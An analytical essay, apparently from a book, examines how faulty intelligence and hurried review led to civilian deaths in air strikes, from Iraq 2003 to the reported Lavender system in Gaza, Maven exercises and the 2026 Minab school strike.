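Marc Garlasco was the Pentagon's chief of high-value targeting during the invasion. He led the cell that tracked Saddam Hussein and other leaders and recommended strikes on them, while Central Command's forward headquarters in Qatar made the decisions. He left the Pentagon two days after Baghdad fell on 9 April and joined Human Rights Watch, which soon sent him to Iraq. He described both jobs to Terry Gross on NPR's *Fresh Air* (2008).

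One of the strikes Garlasco was proud of hit buildings the Iraqi intelligence service had moved into, across the street from a maternity hospital in Baghdad. The planners chose an hour when few people would be outside and set the bombs to explode below ground. They had the aircraft approach over the hospital so the blast would throw debris away from it. Nine 2,000-pound bombs destroyed the buildings. When Garlasco visited, he found that the hospital had lost only a few windows. The planners knew where the buildings were, so precision helped, as it does in the lower half of the table above.

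The intelligence for the attack on al-Majid in Basra on 5 April "looked pretty good", according to Garlasco. His cell had more than one kind of source, but it had to estimate the danger to civilians very quickly. The staff watched the strike on live infrared video from a Predator drone. The first laser-guided bomb landed about three blocks away. The second hit the house, and the staff saw a man thrown into the air. They cheered, believing they had killed al-Majid.

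About two weeks later, Garlasco stood in the crater with an old man whose family had died. The bomb had destroyed the homes on both sides of the target, killing seven members of one family and ten of the other. Both homeowners denied that any Iraqi leader had been there, but they disagreed about whether intelligence officers had been using the house between them. Coalition forces captured al-Majid alive in August.

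Baker uses Garlasco's story to argue that the bombs hit exactly where planners aimed them and only the intelligence was wrong. The first Basra bomb is an exception. The second fits the argument but is a poor example of the problem with locating targets by phone, because it struck the intended house. The false information was the claim that al-Majid was inside, so a coordinate accurate to one centimetre would have led to the same deaths.

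Garlasco's account and *Off Target* are not fully independent, since he worked on the investigation and took some of its photographs. He was also looking back after five years in human rights work. Still, he had little to gain from describing his own team's celebration, and he credited the military for its care. He said he had gone to Iraq hoping to show the "tree huggers" how well the Pentagon had done its job. He also said he had never believed a bomb had a real chance of killing Saddam, because the intelligence was too imprecise and Saddam moved around too skilfully.

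The strikes continued partly because planners could see whether a bomb had hit its aim point but not whether it had killed the right person. After the al-Mansur strike, Major General Stanley McChrystal of the Joint Staff told reporters that the Pentagon had "a hole in the ground" where it wanted one but no firm assessment of who had been there. Vice President Dick Cheney said in May that he thought the strike had killed Saddam. A senior Central Command official told Human Rights Watch that the process for assessing strikes was "broken" and could not keep up with the battle.

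Human Rights Watch argues that commanders should have recognised the pattern before reaching fifty strikes. The criticism is fair, though nobody could search the rubble in a city the enemy still held, and the campaign lasted only three weeks. The Air Force had already faced a similar problem in Afghanistan. Its review, finished in August 2003, found that it had no way to measure how well its rapid targeting there had worked.

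Doubts can also fade inside an organisation before a strike. Lindsay later studied special operations targeting in Iraq and found, in Baker's summary, that a target became hard to question once it had its own briefing slide. Staff had many ways to add material to a target's file but few ways to check the evidence behind it. This finding concerns other units and does not prove that anyone in Garlasco's cell suppressed a doubt, but it suggests why a warning that the manufacturer printed openly might never have reached the officer who approved a strike.

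### The case for speed

A slower process would have had drawbacks. The US military normally planned air strikes one to three days ahead, according to Barnes & Noble's description of a study by John Fyfe, a US Air Force lieutenant colonel. In the 1991 Gulf War, that schedule was useless against mobile missile launchers, which could fire and leave. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain* reported in March 2003 that the Air Force wanted to strike moving and newly discovered targets in under ten minutes, so that they would have no sanctuary. According to *The direction, planning, and implementation of the Operation Iraqi Freedom air campaign*, planners also wanted to support the ground forces quickly enough that the Iraqi army could not organise a coherent defence.

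When the target is a person, delay adds to the location error because he can move. The al-Mansur strike took 45 minutes from the first report to the explosion, including about 12 minutes of flight. Someone who left on foot at the start could have been nearly four kilometres away by the end. Even in ten minutes he could have walked about 800 metres, eight times the margin of error in the phone's location. A faster strike is therefore more likely to arrive before the target leaves, and McChrystal had good reason to be pleased with the 45 minutes.

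*Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting* (Stutz, 2003), an Air Force news story from the last weeks of the campaign, described a team that always estimated the danger to civilians before a strike. The Defense Department official who spoke to Human Rights Watch said the estimate for al-Mansur was inadequate because there was too little time. Both accounts can be true, since a team can make an estimate for every strike and still make some of them badly.

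Speed helps most when the crew can recognise the target on arrival, as they can with a missile launcher but not with a leader inside a house. Even the live video from Basra did not help Garlasco's cell, because it could not show who was indoors.

### Fyfe's comparison of shifts

Fyfe, who wrote *The Evolution of Time Sensitive Targeting* (2005), was a senior duty officer in the air operations centre in Saudi Arabia during the invasion. British and American officers took turns leading shifts there. Baker reports that the American leaders pressed ahead, while the British reviewed the risks and benefits again before approving a strike and on numerous occasions slowed an operation that was moving too fast. The British-led shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant harm to civilians. Fyfe called their influence "a very positive dampening effect". Baker concludes that the delay between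 finding a target and striking it gave people time to catch mistakes.

The study is useful because Fyfe saw the work himself and, as an American officer, had no obvious reason to flatter the British. But the study doesn't isolate the effect of delay. The British also had stricter rules of engagement, so they may have avoided harm by refusing the riskiest strikes rather than by taking more time over each decision. Nobody assigned targets to shifts at random, so one group may have had harder cases.

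The incidents were also rare enough for luck to matter. Suppose the campaign had five serious incidents and the British led a quarter of the strikes. If leadership made no difference, all five would still fall on American-led shifts about 24% of the time. If the British led half the strikes, that would happen only 3% of the time. Baker's summary doesn't give the number of strikes for either group, so the clean British record could be strong or weak evidence. It also doesn't count the legitimate targets that escaped while officers deliberated.

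Fyfe's observations therefore support the modest claim that a cautious officer with the authority to refuse can prevent some bad strikes. They do not show that time alone catches errors. The package for the Chinese embassy spent three weeks in review, and another hour over al-Mansur would not have reduced the 100-metre uncertainty in the phone's position unless somebody had used the time to get a more accurate location. When no better information is available, the only choice left is whether to strike. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch told RFE/RL (2003) that forces should either get better intelligence for attacks on leaders or not carry them out.

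## Machine-assigned targets in large numbers: the Lavender reports and the Maven exercises

Israeli officers who took part in the bombing of Gaza after October 2023 say that their army, unlike the targeting staff in the Belgrade and Iraq cases, knew how often its information was wrong. They say the army used software called Lavender to predict which residents were militants, found in a check that about one prediction in ten was wrong, and then acted on very large numbers of them. The Israeli military denies this.

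The account comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. Abraham spoke to six unnamed intelligence officers, all of whom had served in the war and worked directly with the AI that picked people for assassination.

### How Lavender reportedly scored people

In earlier wars, according to the officers, the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. Someone had to cross-check the evidence that a man was a commander, find out where he lived and establish when he was home, which was feasible for a few dozen people. After Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, whatever his rank. It did not know who most of the junior members were because it had not routinely tracked them.

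Lavender supplied the names. Its developers trained it on data about known members of two armed groups, Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software learned which characteristics these people shared and searched for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It then gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, lists characteristics that such a machine could use, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. In a war, people with no link to any armed group also change phones and move often.

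People chose the score at which a resident became a target, and they changed it over time. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said that superiors shouted at the staff for more targets, and that the threshold for attack was lower on days with too few. At its peak, the list held 37,000 names. Other programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", tracked the people on the list and alerted an officer when one came home. One officer recalled adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped.

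### What the 10% measured

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They judged that it had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the raw intelligence or asking why the software had chosen someone.

At a fixed error rate, the number of wrong names grows in proportion to the list's length. At 10%, a list of 50 commanders contains 5 wrong names and a list of 37,000 contains 3,700. To limit the longer list to 5 wrong names, the army would have needed an error rate of about one in 7,400. West Point's Lieber Institute published a similar estimate that Lavender may have misidentified thousands of civilians.

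The figure of 3,700 is rough. If the sample contained 300 people, the true error rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 7% to 14% by chance alone, or about 2,600 to 5,100 names. A more serious problem is that the threshold changed after the staff drew the sample. People with lower scores resemble known militants less, so more of them are likely to be civilians. As a hypothetical example, if an army started with 10,000 names, 10% of them wrong, and then lowered the threshold to add 27,000 names, 30% of them wrong, it would have 9,100 wrong names and an overall error rate of about 25%. Lowering a threshold to get more targets therefore raises the share of errors as well as their number. The staff could have measured the new error rate by drawing a fresh sample after each change.

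The check also depended on what the staff counted as correct. They looked for affiliation with Hamas, which at the time governed Gaza and employed police and civil defence workers as well as fighters. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data labelled some civil defence workers and employees of the Internal Security Ministry as Hamas operatives. Software trained on those labels will flag people who communicate like civil servants, and a better learning algorithm would only do so more consistently. If the staff checking the sample used the same loose definition, they would have counted a flagged civil defence worker as a correct identification, and the 10% would not include such mistakes.

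These reasons suggest the list had more than 3,700 wrong names. That figure is not an estimate of deaths, because the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list.

### What 20 seconds can establish

B. said that officers checked the software's choices more carefully at first, but because it was right most of the time, they came to check only that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their military wings. They could do this by listening to the target's voice. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target, checked dozens a day, and said he added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". The estimate of civilian harm was a separate step.

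Listening to a voice would expose the mistake if a militant had given his old phone to his wife, but not if he had given it to his son, his brother or a stranger. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes were of the latter kind. The record linking the phone to its owner was out of date. The voice presumably came from the same phone, so the officer was checking the record against the phone that had caused the error.

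If Lavender marked 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 30 of those 100 were women, the voice check would remove the 30 women and leave 70 wrong names among 970, or about 7%. Listening longer for a man's voice would not remove any of the 70. To remove them, the officer would have to find out who was speaking and what else connected him to an armed group.

At 20 seconds each, 37,000 checks take about 206 hours, roughly a week's work for five people. At an hour each, they would take fifty people more than four months. If the longer review caught 80% of 3,700 wrong names, it would remove 2,960 of them, or one for every 12.5 hours of work. One of Abraham's sources defended the short check by saying that a junior militant was not worth the manpower. But the longer review would protect people whom the software had mistaken for junior militants, along with their families, and 12.5 hours is not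 much work to protect them. The shortage of time is also somewhat doubtful, since by B.'s own figures ninety checks take only half an hour, though he may have had plenty of other work.

B.'s better argument for the software was that he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grieving officers picking targets by hand might well have been wrong more than 10% of the time, and nobody can rule that out without a test of their accuracy. But they could not have produced 37,000 names.

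Wrong labels probably account for a small part of the civilian deaths that the officers described. Two of them said that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Another, A., gave the example of a house with one militant and ten civilians. If 10% of targets were mislabeled, a thousand strikes on such houses would kill 900 militants, 100 people marked by mistake and 10,000 bystanders. With perfect labels, the army could cancel 100 of the strikes and spare 1,100 of the 10,100 civilians, or 11%. If it instead bombed 100 real militants at home, civilian deaths would fall by only 1%. On these assumptions, most of the deaths follow from the decision to attack junior militants in their homes and to accept so many bystander deaths.

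The weapons do not fit the pattern of precise execution very well either. Three sources said the army used only unguided bombs on junior targets, to save the expensive guided ones for more important targets.

### The denial and the later evidence

In a statement to the *Guardian*, the IDF, Israel's armed forces, said that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and not a list of people approved for attack. It said it used no AI to identify terrorists or predict whether a person was one. It also said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently, and commanders to weigh the military advantage of each strike against the expected civilian harm. It added that most of its munitions were precision-guided and that pilots could drop the others accurately.

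Part of this is compatible with what the officers said. The IDF was describing its rules while the officers were describing their work, and both could be talking about the same software, which held suspects' names. They would then disagree about whether the analyst did a real examination or just listened for a few seconds.

The IDF's denial that it predicts who is a militant is harder to accept. In 2023 the head of Unit 8200's data science centre gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University, and Abraham obtained the footage and slides. The speaker described software that ranked people by their resemblance to known militants and said the army had used it in May 2021. He stressed that people made the final decisions. The NZ Herald described Lavender as a machine-learning tool that gives a percentage score. The scoring is therefore fairly well supported, but the best-known numbers depend on the anonymous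 officers' accounts.

| Figure | Who gave it | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| 37,000 people | Four of the six officers | The list at its longest, not the people attacked |
| 10% errors | Several officers | A sample of several hundred people, about two weeks into the war |
| 20 seconds | One officer, B. | The time he took to confirm that a target was male |

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, judged that the army had used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but cautioned that outsiders could not fully assess the claims without access to the IDF's systems. Many later articles repeat the three figures, and counting each article as a confirmation would be the mistake that NATO's reviewers made over Belgrade. Human Rights Watch (2024) also relied partly on media reports for its account of the army's digital tools, but it had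 some unpublished material, including personal data on Gaza's residents that the army had apparently put online by accident.

In September 2026, *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) introduced a documentary based on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. The title is the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. The directors had already published some of the testimony, so the film is not independent of the earlier articles. The directors report that in many cases the intended target was not in the house, which is a separate error from marking the wrong person and would make the figures above worse.

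Abraham and Szor argue that the army killed civilians on purpose, not through error, and that the supposed target was often incidental. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, makes a similar case. He cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting two days into the war, at which Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the air force had hit only 1,500 targets. When told that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets, Netanyahu replied that he didn't care about targets and wanted buildings brought down. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, about 430 a day. Ben Daniel argues that the software supplied the large number of targets and made each strike look like a separate lawful decision. If he is right, the fault lay in the purpose of the specification, and more accurate labels would have changed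 little.

The IDF also disputes the film. Ynet's *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths* (2026) reports that the IDF called that claim "completely false" and said that nobody could independently verify the interviewee's service or role. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* presented the opposite view, that the technology helps estimate and reduce harm to civilians.

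Casualty figures cannot show how accurate Lavender was. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reported that a classified Israeli database listed about 8,900 militants as killed by May 2025. But even if the army had identified every target correctly, 83% of the dead would be civilians if five bystanders died with each militant. The percentage covers the whole war, and it combines deaths from wrong labels, absent targets and harm to bystanders with deaths from strikes that had nothing to do with Lavender.

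### How Maven works

Maven, the American system, mainly finds objects in images and moves them through the stages of a strike, whereas Lavender reportedly produced names. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) draws on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors and on a visit to an exercise, and it leaves out operational details. Baker worked out how Maven's screens function from Palantir's demonstrations, conference talks and training material.

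Maven combines images and other data from satellites, drones and radar. Operators used to work in eight or nine separate programs and move data between them by hand. Maven's image-recognition software searches for objects, classifies them and gives each identification a confidence score. An analyst reviews the images the software highlights and can turn a point on the map into a formal detection with three clicks.

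Maven adds the detection to a queue, shown on screen as columns, one for each stage of the decision. Staff move the target from left to right as they finish each stage. Maven also suggests which aircraft, drone or missile could attack it and with what weapon, and ranks the options. An officer picks one. Depending on who is using the system, the target then goes to another officer for approval or straight to the unit that will fire. After the attack, analysts can store their damage assessment in Maven.

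Having everything in one place prevents some errors, such as mistyping a coordinate while copying it from one program to another, but it does not make the underlying records accurate. A high confidence score means that an object looks like a truck or a launcher, and the software may be right about that even if nobody knows whose it is.

An older American system failed at the even simpler task of identifying trucks. In the late 1960s, as Baker recounts, the US military scattered 20,000 sensors along the Ho Chi Minh trail, and computers in Thailand used the signals to direct air strikes at supply convoys. The sensors could not distinguish a truck from an ox cart, and the North Vietnamese triggered them with recordings of engines. The air force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks over the campaign, but the CIA found that the claims for a single year exceeded the number of trucks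 thought to exist in North Vietnam.

Modern image recognition is far better, but its accuracy also varies with conditions. Soldiers told Probasco that they noticed Maven's algorithms getting worse when the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve them. They could not have predicted the decline from average accuracy on clear days, just as Lavender's 90% figure did not apply to every threshold.

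Palantir added a language model to Maven in late 2024, years after the rest of the system was in use. Analysts can use it to search and summarise intelligence reports in plain English, and Baker places Anthropic's Claude in this part of the system. He argues that the public argument about Claude was a distraction because language models do not detect targets, combine sensor data or choose weapons. This is convincing for detection, but analysts decide what a site is partly by reading reports, and a summary that left out the only report of a change of use could mislead them. Product descriptions cannot establish how much officers relied on such summaries in a given strike, and whether AI contributed to the bombing of the school in Minab is still disputed.

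### Twenty soldiers and a thousand decisions

The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began in 2020 as a tabletop game. Soldiers practise finding possible targets, identifying them, excluding the unlawful ones, ranking the rest and assigning them to units. They start with simulations and end by firing live rounds at practice targets. The series is still running. In Scarlet Dragon 26-1, according to the Department of War, a rocket unit practised deploying from a transport aircraft while receiving target data through Maven.

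Probasco reports that a cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. Many regard the 2003 cell as the most efficient in American military history, but it is an awkward benchmark because all fifty strikes on Iraqi leaders in that campaign failed to kill the intended person. Matching its speed with so few people is impressive, but it does not show that the targets were the right ones. An exercise is also a poor test of that unless the organisers plant false records among the practice targets.

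Army leaders hope that Maven will let a unit make 1,000 good decisions an hour. Baker divides this among 20 people and gets 72 seconds per decision for each person. In general, if *n* people make *D* decisions an hour and *k* of them must look at each one, each look can last

3,600 × *n* ÷ (*D* × *k*) seconds.

With *n* = 20, *D* = 1,000 and *k* = 1, that is 72 seconds. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander must all look at each target, each has an average of 24 seconds, close to B.'s 20 seconds. With 2,000 people and one look per target, each look could last two hours.

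The goal is somewhat less alarming than it sounds, because Probasco's thousand decisions include decisions to dismiss a target, and staff need not divide their time evenly. If they rejected 900 obvious non-targets in 20 seconds each, they would have nine minutes for each of the other 100. The figure is also a goal, not a measured result, although C4ISRNET quoted an officer as saying that soldiers could already complete a "target pass" in under a minute.

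Even nine minutes is too short to repeat the intelligence agencies' vetting, for which the 2016 standards allowed days. The operator can confirm that somebody vetted the target and look at a recent image. This may be enough if the vetting was good and nothing has changed since, but a target that Maven detected an hour ago may not have been vetted at all.

### Experiments on automation bias

Whether people would catch more errors if they had more time depends partly on automation bias, which Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* defines as relying too much on an automated system, even against contrary evidence. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) examined incidents with Tesla's driver assistance, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and US Army and Navy air defences, and concluded that the bias can lead knowledgeable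 users into obvious mistakes. However, studies of accidents cannot show how common the bias is, because they leave out cases where a user overruled the machine and no accident followed.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested automation bias on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants did an identification task in a national security setting, with help from an aid described as either a human or an AI, and as either highly competent or less so. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance.

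Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Reliance on the AI also depended on how difficult the task was and how the aid was described. The effect of the description bears on Lavender, because telling officers that the software is 90% accurate describes it as competent. However, the study's participants were members of the public, and nobody would die if they were wrong.

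A newer study used cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Horowitz, quoted in Defense One (2026), took it as a sign that training could reduce automation bias in military personnel, but warned that the cadets' training was probably not typical of the armed forces.

Training would not have solved the problem that B. described. The experiments measure how people behave when they are free to disagree with a machine, but Abraham's sources said the army had, in effect, told them to treat Lavender's output as an order. An officer can obey such an instruction without having any bias.

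A reviewer may also have good reason to agree with a machine that is usually right. If the machine marks 1,000 people, 900 of them correctly, a hurried reviewer who rejects half of the wrong names and a fifth of the right ones makes the correct decision 770 times. A reviewer who approves everyone does so 900 times, so if superiors count only correct decisions, the best policy is to approve every name without looking. Yet the hurried reviewer prevents 50 wrong strikes while blocking 180 right ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong strike does more than 3.6 times as much harm as a right one does good.

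## The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, a town near the Strait of Hormuz. The building had once been part of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) naval base next door. American target records still listed it as part of the base about ten years after a wall went up between the two.

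The Pentagon investigated the strike, but its findings were still secret in late November, when *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reviewed the war's use of targeting software. Most of what the public knows about the causes comes from anonymous officials who spoke to Bloomberg, CNN, the *New York Times*, Reuters and a few other outlets. Some may have spoken to more than one outlet, so agreement between the reports is weaker evidence than it looks. The building's history is much easier to establish, because satellites photographed it year after year.

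### From naval base to school

Images from 2013 show the school building and the base inside one compound, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which drew on a CNN investigation. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* found that a wall separated them by mid-2015. By 2016 the school had its own entrance, and by 2018 bright murals covered its outer walls. A 2018 image shows a football pitch and playground markings, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation.

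The school could be identified from public web pages, without satellite imagery. Its website had photographs of girls in pink and white uniforms and gave its location as "behind Asef Brigade", a missile unit of the IRGC's navy. A local business directory showed the alley with a sign reading "Girls School". The school belonged to a network of 59 schools affiliated with the IRGC, which probably explains its location, but its pupils were still civilians.

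At least one American intelligence analyst noticed in 2019, while studying possible targets in Iran, that the site had changed and wrote a note about it, people familiar with the investigation told Bloomberg (Manson, 2026). The analyst entered the note in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, and it never reached the military's commanders. The *New York Times* had earlier reported that an analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one other person. Staff reviewed the site several more times in the following years without correcting the database.

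It is not clear how targeting staff kept missing the school. The *New York Times* reported that they worked from images that nobody had updated for seven years. In February 2026, images that old would have dated from about 2019, when the murals had been up for at least a year. If that report is right, the images may already have shown a school, and either the staff did not look closely at the building or the images were not clear enough. CNN's sources described the intelligence as ten years old. An image from 2016 would have shown the wall and the new entrance but perhaps no murals, and a wall between two buildings on a military base is not suspicious in itself.

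Staff may have reviewed the compound as a whole rather than its separate buildings. The blogger dolos, in *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, guesses that the whole facility had a single database entry with several aim points, one of them on the building that later became the school. A reviewer who asked whether the entry still described a naval base could then have answered yes every time, which would have been right about the compound but wrong about the school. This is conjecture, but it fits both the repeated reviews and the way American target records work.

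### The strike

Missiles began to hit the compound at around 10:45 in the morning, according to local media. Reuters found signs of at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres. The school was the northernmost of at least seven buildings hit, and nothing else within five kilometres showed damage from a strike between 28 February and 2 March. Planners had evidently selected each building individually. The weapons seem to have been accurate, and less accurate ones might have missed the school.

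President Donald Trump suggested on 9 March that Iran might have Tomahawks, the American cruise missiles that seemed to have hit the site. No official has offered evidence that it does. Reuters showed five munitions experts a video of a missile hitting a nearby building in the compound. Four identified it as a Tomahawk, and the fifth thought it was a glide bomb. Iranian media published photographs of Tomahawk parts. A forensics expert found no sign that the photographs were fake, though Reuters could not confirm that the parts came from the school.

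Stronger evidence comes from the American military's own preliminary inquiry, which had found the United States at fault by 11 March, according to The New York Times (2026). The Washington Post (2026) broadly confirmed this with an American official and another person who knew about the targeting. The government had still not directly accepted blame by July, when the Associated Press (2026) reconstructed the attack, but by then there was no other serious explanation of who fired the missile.

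The Americans more likely hit the school by mistake than on purpose, because the false record explains why the building was on the target list, and the published claims of intent have no comparable evidence behind them. Al Jazeera's investigations unit argued that the building had been clearly separate from the base for at least ten years, and that the pattern of strikes might point to a deliberate attack on the school. The images prove that anyone who looked carefully could have known it was a school, but not that the people who approved the target had looked. The analyst's note is evidence that someone in the American government knew, but by Bloomberg's account it was kept where the people who approved the target would not have seen it. As with the Belgrade embassy, the explanation that the strike was a mistake comes from the side that fired, which has an interest in its being seen as an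 accident.

### How many people died

The published figures differ widely, and they do not all count the same thing.

| Who gave the figure | Children or students killed | Total killed |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva | 150 | Not given |
| Iranian Red Crescent | Not given | 175 |
| Iranian state media | 168 | 182 |
| Bloomberg, June | 120 | Nearly 200 |
| Bloomberg, September | At least 123 | More than 150 |

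Reuters reported the first two figures but could not independently confirm the death toll. Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cited Iranian state media for the count of 168 children and 14 adults. Bloomberg's June figures come from Manson's report, and the later ones come from *Bloomberg* (2026), a summary in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti.

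The sources disagree even more about the adults than about the children. Iranian state media counted 14 adults, while Bloomberg's June figures imply nearly 80. Some of the difference may come from people who died on the base, since Reuters described the 175 as everyone killed in Minab that day. None of these reports gives separate counts for the school and the base. Satellite images from 2 March showed long rows of new graves in the town cemetery, which confirm that very many people died but not how many. It seems safe to say that the missile killed more than a hundred children.

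### Two databases and a note

American target records begin in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the Defense Intelligence Agency runs. According to the legal journal Just Security, the agency had labelled the school building a legitimate military target because it had once been part of the base. MIDB dates from the 1980s, and staff still update it largely by hand, so someone must notice a change and someone with access must enter it.

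In Minab the first of these steps worked. Manson reports that intelligence staff use at least two other databases to record what they see in images, but that nobody ever connected them to MIDB. Colleagues who open the same database can see a note made there, but the staff who assemble target folders work from MIDB. Unless someone copied the note across, they would still see the building listed as military.

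The gap also kept a rule in the Joint Chiefs' 2016 standards from working. The rule called for new vetting after an observed change of use. An analyst had observed that part of a naval base had become a primary school, which is plainly such a change, but the rule can work only if the observation reaches the people responsible for vetting.

Outdated target data was a common problem. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that in the mid-2010s some records for places where the United States had fought little, such as Syria, were 10 to 20 years out of date. Staff worked double shifts and weekends to update them by hand. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, the intelligence agencies used new satellite images and other sources to update several thousand old targets there. Updating the most important information took more than a year.

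That gives a rough idea of what a thorough update of the Iranian list would have required. If "several thousand" means 3,000 and the work took twelve months, the staff updated 250 targets a month. At that rate, checking the 1,000 targets that American forces struck on the first day would have taken four months. The comparison is crude, because a small, recently examined target needs little work and the agencies could have assigned more people. But staff who began only weeks before the war could not have checked every target to that standard.

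The Pentagon plans to replace MIDB with the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), which uses machine learning to automate more of the work but is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The Pentagon therefore knew of a problem more than five years before the strike, and Tenet had described much the same problem to Congress in 1999.

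Replacing MIDB would not by itself have saved the school, because engineers who copied its entries into a faster system would have copied the false label too. A link between the databases would have been more useful, because the 2019 note could then have appeared beside the entry for the base. An unpublished Pentagon document on targeting, revised in April 2026 and seen by Bloomberg, says that everyone in the process should share standardised intelligence and not rely on local databases. It also says that nobody has yet settled on a single way to do this.

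The no-strike list might have protected the school despite the wrong entry in MIDB. If the school had been on the list, a search for protected places would have turned up the conflict with that entry. A former Pentagon official told the Associated Press, in a story carried by TribLive, that staff knew the list was out of date and that work on it stopped after the department cut the office responsible. Central Command, which ran the war, disputed reports about how few people it had left for such work.

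### The warnings before the war

The 2019 note identified the right site, but commanders never saw it. CNN reported on 7 July that they saw more general warnings. Three sources said that both MIDB and MARS clearly marked information about Iranian targets as needing an update before use, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Two of the three gave "expediency" as the reason, according to Cohen.

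Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, summarised the sources' account of how this happened. In the last days before the war and for some weeks after it began, Pentagon leaders pressed junior officers to produce targets quickly. Central Command and the intelligence analysts did not have time to update everything, so they started with missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that posed the most direct threat to American forces. Many less important targets, including the compound in Minab, still had old information when the strikes began.

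It was reasonable to start with launchers. They move, so information about them goes out of date within hours, and any launcher the Americans missed might fire at them. But this order ranked targets by the danger to American forces, without accounting for the danger to civilians from a mistake. Ten-year-old information about a fixed site near a town puts residents at serious risk, even if the site matters little to the war.

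The staff could also have left the unchecked targets alone for the time being. A building too unimportant to check before the war rarely needs to be destroyed on the first morning. Commanders could answer that a naval base near the Strait of Hormuz might have threatened ships, and that surprise is greatest at the start. Reuters could not establish whether the IRGC was still using the base, so it is hard to judge what harm a delay would have done. The American command could not have judged this either if nobody there had checked whether the base was in use.

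Warnings that apply to many records are easy to ignore. Suppose 600 of 1,000 targets have a warning, and all ten wrong targets are among the 600. An officer who dismisses a warning will be right 59 times out of 60, and after a few dozen harmless cases the warnings will seem like a formality. They are still useful, because if the commander struck only the other 400 targets until analysts had checked the 600, none of the ten wrong buildings would be hit. These numbers are invented, and no report gives the real proportion of Iranian targets with a warning.

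CNN's account does not name the commanders, and it isn't clear whether any of them saw a warning attached to the Minab site in particular or only knew that much of the Iranian data was old. The second would still be a serious fault, but a different one. The sources also had an interest in this account, because intelligence staff who say that commanders ignored the warnings shift blame away from the agency that kept the bad record.

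### Whether anyone vetted the target

Vetting is meant to catch this kind of mistake, but the Joint Chiefs had made it optional to avoid overwhelming the agencies. The Decoder reports that a former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a new campaign. Planners have had most first-day targets on file for years, so there is both time and more reason to vet them.

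Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it asked for vetting. If it didn't, the military failed to use a procedure that might have saved the school. If the agencies did vet the site, they voted for a strike on a school that was visible in commercial satellite images, and making vetting compulsory would not be enough to prevent another such strike. CNN's report that analysts never updated the less important targets makes it more likely that vetting was skipped. But an agency could also have vetted the site years earlier, or approved it from the same old entry.

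Reviewers should have checked the target again shortly before the strike. Former military officials told Albergotti, of the news site Semafor, that people normally recheck targets in the last 24 to 48 hours. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare new and old satellite images pixel by pixel. Relying on reviewers to request the comparison is a weakness, because it is most useful when they have not noticed anything odd. Nobody has said publicly whether a reviewer requested a comparison in this case.

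Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting was a neglected profession that had withered over two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could hardly find people to do it. These claims can both be true, because a commander who is short of analysts can still decide to strike fewer targets.

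### The report nobody has seen

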